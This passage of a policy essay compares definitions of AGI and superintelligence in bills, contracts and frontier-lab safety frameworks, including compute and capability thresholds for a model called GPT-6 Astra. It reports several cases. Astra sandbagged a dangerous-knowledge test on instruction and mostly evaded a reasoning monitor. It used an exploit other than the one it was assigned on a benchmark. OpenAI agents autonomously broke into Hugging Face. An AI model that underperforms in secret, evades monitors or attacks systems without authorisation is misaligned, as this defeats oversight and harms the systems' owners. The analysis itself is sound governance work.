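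The alternative test also became narrower. "Undermining" a government could include spreading false stories about an election, which is much easier than overthrowing one. A court might still read "undermining" narrowly, since the summary lists it as a way of disempowering humanity.

Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives a third version. It describes the banned system as one that exceeds human cognitive ability, without specifying in how many domains. Read literally, that might include a chess program. A court would apply the bill's own text, not these summaries. But legislators, reporters and voters often rely on summaries, so they may disagree about the bill because they have different systems in mind.

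The bill has not become law, and from the start it was unlikely to pass a Congress controlled by Republicans. Common Dreams reports that the sponsors wanted it to be a top priority for Democrats if they won back both chambers in November. New members don't take their seats until January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse, so supporters would have to introduce this one again.

### Testing the ban on GPT-6 Astra

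Neither of the sponsors' descriptions specifies which humans the system must match or exceed. The table shows how much the choice of humans affects the verdict on GPT-6 Astra. It omits the alternative test about disempowering humanity.

| People compared with Astra | Early summary | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | Probably covered | Arguable |
| Skilled adults in each domain | Arguable | Not shown |
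| The best human in each domain | Probably not covered | Almost certainly not covered |

Astra's results in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3 support treating it as covered, but its weaker results on office processes and the trouble OpenAI's agents have with longer research tasks count against this.

The verdict also depends on what counts as a domain. Hendrycks and colleagues score ten mental abilities, and GPT-5 matched a well-educated adult in only two of them: mathematics, and reading and writing. If those abilities were the domains, Astra would need to exceed people in at least six to pass the later test. If the domains were university subjects, a prosecutor could point to many exams on which the best models beat most graduates. The sponsors' summaries do not rule out either method.

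Newer models have the same problem. In the early December newsletter *AI #197*, thezvi names GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model and finds it more intelligent than before but less useful in many ways. A court would have to decide whether the law concerns the best work a model can do or the work it usually does.

Under the early description, the sponsors may have proposed to ban a product that went on sale the same day, though they probably did not intend to. Casar told reporters that the bill targets AI that builds more advanced versions of itself without human input, and the September release describes machines that people cannot control. A system could be as good as most people at most office work and still obey instructions.

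The alternative test comes closer to that concern, but it describes an ability that nobody can safely test. The similar definition in the draft treaty on ASI has the same problem.

### Two ways of merging the tiers

The order and the bill both blur the boundaries between AI, AGI and ASI. The order applies the name of the highest tier to every tier. The bill reserves that name for dangerous systems, but its sponsors set the threshold low enough, at least at first, to include AGI. The table below shows the bill's comparison with skilled adults and again leaves out the alternative test.

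| System | The order's "Super Intelligence" | Early summary of the bill | Release of 23 September | Bostrom's superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | No | No | No |
| AlphaFold | Yes | No | No | No |
| Equal to skilled adults at all mental work | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Slightly better than skilled adults in most domains | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Much better than the best humans in practically every field | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

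The third system is AGI by most definitions. The fourth shows that even the sponsors' stricter wording does not require the large lead over people that Bostrom had in mind. The sponsors may have intended this, because a ban that took effect only once a system far surpassed people could come too late.

In September, Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", apparently meaning AI in general. Casar replied the next day that experts were warning superintelligence could kill countless people, and added, "But Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it." Common Dreams concluded that Trump did not seem to know that the word already had a specific meaning. Trump may have no settled view on whether to build ASI, although the exchange sounds like a disagreement about it.

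The order also makes it harder for federal officials to write about the difference, because an official who wants to warn that ASI is more dangerous than existing software now has to explain which kind of "Super Intelligence" they mean. The bill's proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would have a name that the executive branch is supposed to avoid, although a name set by statute would override the order.

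The bill is consistent with the hypothesis that naming a stage gives people something to ban, but it does not show that the word "superintelligence" led Sanders to want a ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that he had already sided with Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, against data centres. Sanders also cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which would be alarming whether or not anyone used the word "superintelligence". We cannot tell from the bill's text whether he adopted the language of superintelligence because it suited restrictions he already favoured, or whether the prospect of superintelligence persuaded him to go further.

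### Earlier American definitions

Exactly a year before Trump signed his order, two other senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill that defines artificial superintelligence. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. It was still in committee in April 2026, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

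Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a definition with three parts: the system can operate on its own for long periods in open-ended environments, it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains, and it could modify itself to get around human control. A chatbot that equalled people at most mental work would satisfy the second part but might fail the other two. This definition is therefore closer to the systems people fear than "matches or exceeds" alone.

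Summaries of this bill differ too. Congress Docket describes the required performance as "superhuman", while Legisletter's wording is "match or exceed". A system that exactly matched human performance would meet only the second description.

The difference would matter less here than in the Sanders–Casar bill because the Hawley–Blumenthal definition mainly sets what the Department of Energy must assess. If the department's staff studied a system just below the definition of ASI, they would mainly waste some effort, whereas a prosecutor who made the same mistake under a ban could send someone to prison. Another definition, based on the amount of computing used in training, determines which developers must take part. Those who refused would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also develop options for extreme cases, including nationalisation.

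The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires even less precision about AGI. It orders the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to study how advanced AI, including AGI, may develop and how the armed forces should adopt and govern it. The committee can do this without deciding exactly where AGI begins, and it may learn something from comparing several definitions.

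This provision is some evidence that talk of AGI can lead lawmakers to prepare early, but they might have prepared for advanced AI without the term. Generals already had reasons to study autonomous weapons and cyberattacks, and the committee could have done the same job under the heading "future AI systems".

### One dialogue with two names

After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, the two governments announced regular talks about AI. The American side called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The American side said both governments had agreed to the new term, but Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it.

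For now the two names mean nearly the same thing, because Washington uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI. Officials can warn each other about a dangerous incident without agreeing on what to call the technology. Diplomats often let each side use its own name for something so that talks can go ahead.

The difference would become a problem if the two governments tried to negotiate limits. American negotiators might read a promise "not to deploy superintelligence without human control" as covering every AI system, while Chinese negotiators might read it as covering only a future, far more capable kind. They would need to include a definition in the agreement itself, preferably one that uses neither name.

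Neither the two names nor the shared dialogue shows whether the governments agree about the risks. China may have rejected Trump's term or just kept to its usual vocabulary. Trump describes "Super Intelligence" as something to win, but a country can want to beat a rival and still want a direct way to communicate with it.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The most consequential definition of AGI may have been in a private contract. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and much more later, in return for rights to OpenAI's technology. According to OpenAI's public description of its structure, these rights covered only pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, using the charter's standard of "most economically valuable work".

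A declaration of AGI would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable systems, so Microsoft had a reason to want a high bar for AGI and OpenAI had a reason to want a low one. The charter's definition could support either position, since it does not specify which work should be tested or who should test it. OpenAI's board was supposed to serve humanity as a whole, but its own company could gain if the board decided that AGI had been reached.

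In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before that OpenAI would reach AGI when it had developed systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. The figure came from the maximum total return that OpenAI owed its earliest investors, including Microsoft. This test is a sensible way to settle when the investors have received enough, but it is a flawed test of intelligence because a narrow product can earn a fortune, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out with the iPhone. If two companies sold the same AI system at different prices, the test could count only one of them as having AGI.

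Even the financial test needed some judgement. A system "able to generate" $100 billion need not have earned the money yet, so someone had to forecast its sales. According to the same reporting, OpenAI's board had "reasonable discretion" to decide.

On 28 October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms requiring a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. This dealt with OpenAI's conflict of interest, but the announcement did not say who would sit on the panel or which definition it would use. Experts who disagreed about AGI would probably have disagreed on the panel too.

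Microsoft and OpenAI also made less depend on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

The clause had lost its force within a year, so when Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at Astra's launch that he thought AGI had arrived, his remark didn't change what either company owed the other. A year earlier, it would have raised questions about billions of dollars.

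The history of the clause suggests that "AGI" was hard to use even for two companies with excellent lawyers and access to the systems. They relied first on a board's judgement, then on a sum of money, then on outside experts and fixed dates, and finally dropped the term. But OpenAI was also restructuring and wanted more freedom to work with other partners, and Microsoft wanted secure access to OpenAI's models, so either company might have given up even a clear definition of AGI to get something it wanted more.

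Lawmakers can copy only part of this solution. Microsoft and OpenAI mainly needed to divide rights and revenue, which they could do with fixed dates. A government that wants to stop dangerous systems cannot rely on a date such as 2032, because the systems may arrive earlier, later or not at all.

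## Rules based on measured thresholds instead of tiers

Governments that cannot agree on what AGI or ASI means can instead attach duties to something measurable. A compute threshold applies when a developer uses more than a set number of computing operations to train a model. A capability threshold applies when a model proves able to do something dangerous, such as break into well-protected computers. The rules and the record of how companies have applied them can show what triggers a duty and what follows, but not whether the danger begins at the threshold.

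### Counting operations

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including any model with "high impact capabilities". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations, which are simple calculations such as multiplying two numbers.

The EU allows for the presumption being wrong in either direction, so the threshold mainly determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the argument. Technology's Legal Edge explains that a developer above the threshold can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

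California's SB 53 (2025) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages. Only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year must publish a safety framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

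The two federal bills that define ASI also use a count of operations. In the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the count determines which systems the Department of Energy must test. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* adds that only Congress could approve a new definition. In the Sanders–Casar bill, The Standard reports, the count determines which systems fall under the pause in development. The bill's ban on ASI depends instead on its contested wording about human abilities.

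| Rule | Operations | What it triggers | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Presumption of high-impact capabilities | The Commission can amend it |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Duties for frontier developers | Annual updates, according to Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10²⁶ | Federal testing | The energy secretary proposes, Congress approves |
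| Sanders–Casar bill | At least 10²⁵ | Pause in development | A new AI secretary adjusts it every year |

People can agree on a measure of compute much more easily than on one of intelligence. Two engineers with the same training records should arrive at about the same count. Developers can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists, but they should know in advance that it will cross a compute threshold, because large training runs need a lot of planning. Pinsent Masons takes this point about planning from the EU law's recitals.

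### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Suppose a dangerous ability takes just over 10²⁵ operations to produce today. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and also list an estimate of ten times.

| Years from now | Operations needed, threefold gains | Operations needed, tenfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
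| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 10²² |

After one year, a developer could produce the ability without crossing the EU's line. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would require less than 10²⁵ in about two years at the slower rate and in one year at the faster rate. Both rates are broad averages, and the computation needed for a particular skill, such as designing a virus, could fall at a different pace.

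A fixed threshold can also end up covering too many models. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, and at fourfold growth the largest run is 64 times bigger after three years. By then, a threshold that once covered only a few leading models would cover many that are far behind the leaders. Lawmakers should therefore raise the threshold over time if they want to monitor the newest models, but lower it if they want to catch a dangerous ability. The EU text requires the Commission to keep its thresholds in line with "the state of the art" and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change them, but it doesn't settle which aim comes first.

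An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, was vetoed by the governor in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and also cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices. The cost condition was a flaw, because cheaper chips could have taken models out of the law. If the price of 10²⁶ operations fell from $150 million one year to $90 million the next, a model trained with the same number of operations would no longer be covered. A state body would have set the operations threshold from 2027, but the $100 million threshold would have stayed.

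The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may be needed then. The $500 million condition has the same weakness as the count of operations, since a small company with good algorithms could fall below both thresholds.

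Training compute also doesn't measure what people add to a model after training. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, although its training was the same each time.

Lawmakers can keep a threshold useful for longer by setting it lower. If the ability in the table is the one they fear, a threshold of 10²⁴ would cover models with that ability for about two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster. A lower threshold also covers more harmless models, which seems acceptable if crossing it only means that a developer has to run some tests. This is harder to defend in the Sanders–Casar bill, under which nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until a new department had its staff and rules.

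### From a definition to a safeguard

Capability thresholds try to name the danger directly. The most detailed public record of one in use concerns Astra and cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is "High" in an area if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented one. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. Bloomberg did not report any duties attached to OpenAI's five levels, which run from chatbots to organisations.

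In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal. ("Hardened" means that the owners have added extra protections.)

Testing starts with automated evaluations. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each one in advance and treats a score above it as a sign that the model may have reached the level. Experts can then investigate further. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which recommends a rating and judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leaders make the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

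On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and that it had begun monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later.

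Astra's score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

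The expert tests were closer to the definition. Human experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours, it broke into a copy of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

The safeguards had to address both criminals using the model and the model launching attacks on its own. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests, and in tests it refused 91.5 percent of prompts designed to trick it, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other software monitors for misuse and unauthorised actions, and can stop a task. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

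### How much room the definitions leave

One browser and one operating system may not count as "many" systems. The outside tester Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A strict reader of the definition could have rated Astra High. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which caused some delay.

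The biological rating depended on how OpenAI scored refusals. One multiple-choice test covers practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in print, and its indicative threshold is 80 percent. Astra answered 63 percent correctly, but its score rises to 90 percent if its many refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI counts them this way because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. Scored this way, Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. For three newer tests of Critical ability, OpenAI set provisional thresholds using a survey of 14 outside experts.

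Anthropic has a threshold called CB-2 for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed CB-2. These judgements can both be true, but to check them an outsider would need to know how novel a weapon must be and how much help crosses the threshold. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. The company also looks for early signs that a model is approaching one of these levels.

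Companies also disagree about what speed of AI progress is dangerous. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman AI researcher or, for several months in a row, a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024. A threefold speed-up in research would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's speed threshold. METR's range for Anthropic's overall speed-up includes values above and below Anthropic's twofold threshold.

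A model can do badly on a capability test on purpose, a problem that counting operations avoids. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it held back in its real evaluations. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed.

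### Companies that write and judge their own rules

A company that writes an unclear rule can also decide what the rule means, as OpenAI did in a dispute over an earlier model. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports that outside experts accused the company of leaving out required safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

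The framework gives some support to both sides, because its list of required safeguards has no such condition but the description of the risk in the next column does. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early summary, said these safeguards were "probably" required. OpenAI settled the question itself, although a court or regulator could have done so. The agents that later broke into Hugging Face worked on their own for days.

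The rule for Critical models had a larger gap. It required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but did not define them. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023. When OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating two weeks later, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. Outsiders could read about the safeguards OpenAI had chosen, but that version contained no standard for Critical models to judge them by.

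OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The break-in was at least part of the reason for these pauses, so they are only partial evidence that the thresholds work.

Companies can also weaken a promise before it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may give the lead to a careless one. But the leading companies are often close together, so Anthropic may seldom have a large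 enough lead for a pause to apply.

OpenAI's framework has a milder version of the same idea. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, as long as it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. A law that applies to every company would remove much of the reason for such clauses, at least within one country.

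### What thresholds solve, and what they leave out

A model's uneven abilities are much less of a problem for thresholds than for tiers. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and below High in AI research, and a single verdict on AGI could not have conveyed those differences. Unlike Brockman's remark about AGI, the cybersecurity rating also had a consequence, which was to restrict access to Astra's most advanced abilities.

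The phrase "many hardened systems" is as open to argument as "most economically valuable work", and someone still has to choose which people to compare a model with. But the arguments are narrower, and new tests can settle more of them because people know what a successful break-in looks like. Compute thresholds use almost no vague words. Much like the $100 billion profit test for AGI, though, they are easy to measure but only loosely connected to what a system can do.

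Thresholds also cover only listed dangers. OpenAI took persuasion off its list in 2025 because persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm. A model that could replace half of all office workers might cross none of the remaining thresholds, so a finance ministry would get no warning from them. Thresholds also reveal little about ordinary progress. OpenAI dropped its "Low" and "Medium" levels because they played no part in its decisions, but *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* describes this as a loss because the levels had helped people compare models. A scale like "Levels of AGI" is still more useful for planning and explanation.

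The growth of AI affects thresholds as much as tiers. OpenAI went from its first model rated High in cybersecurity to its first rated Critical in about seven months. An annual review, as in the Sanders–Casar bill, suits steady change, but if the length of task a model can handle doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between reviews.

A stronger rule would use a compute threshold, set with a generous margin, to determine which developers must submit a model for testing. Independent testers would rate the model, and a statute would set the consequences of each rating. The department in the Sanders–Casar bill would do part of this. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, it would monitor advanced systems for abilities such as evading shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Its testers would have to interpret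 vague definitions just as OpenAI's do, but they would not be rating their own employer's product.
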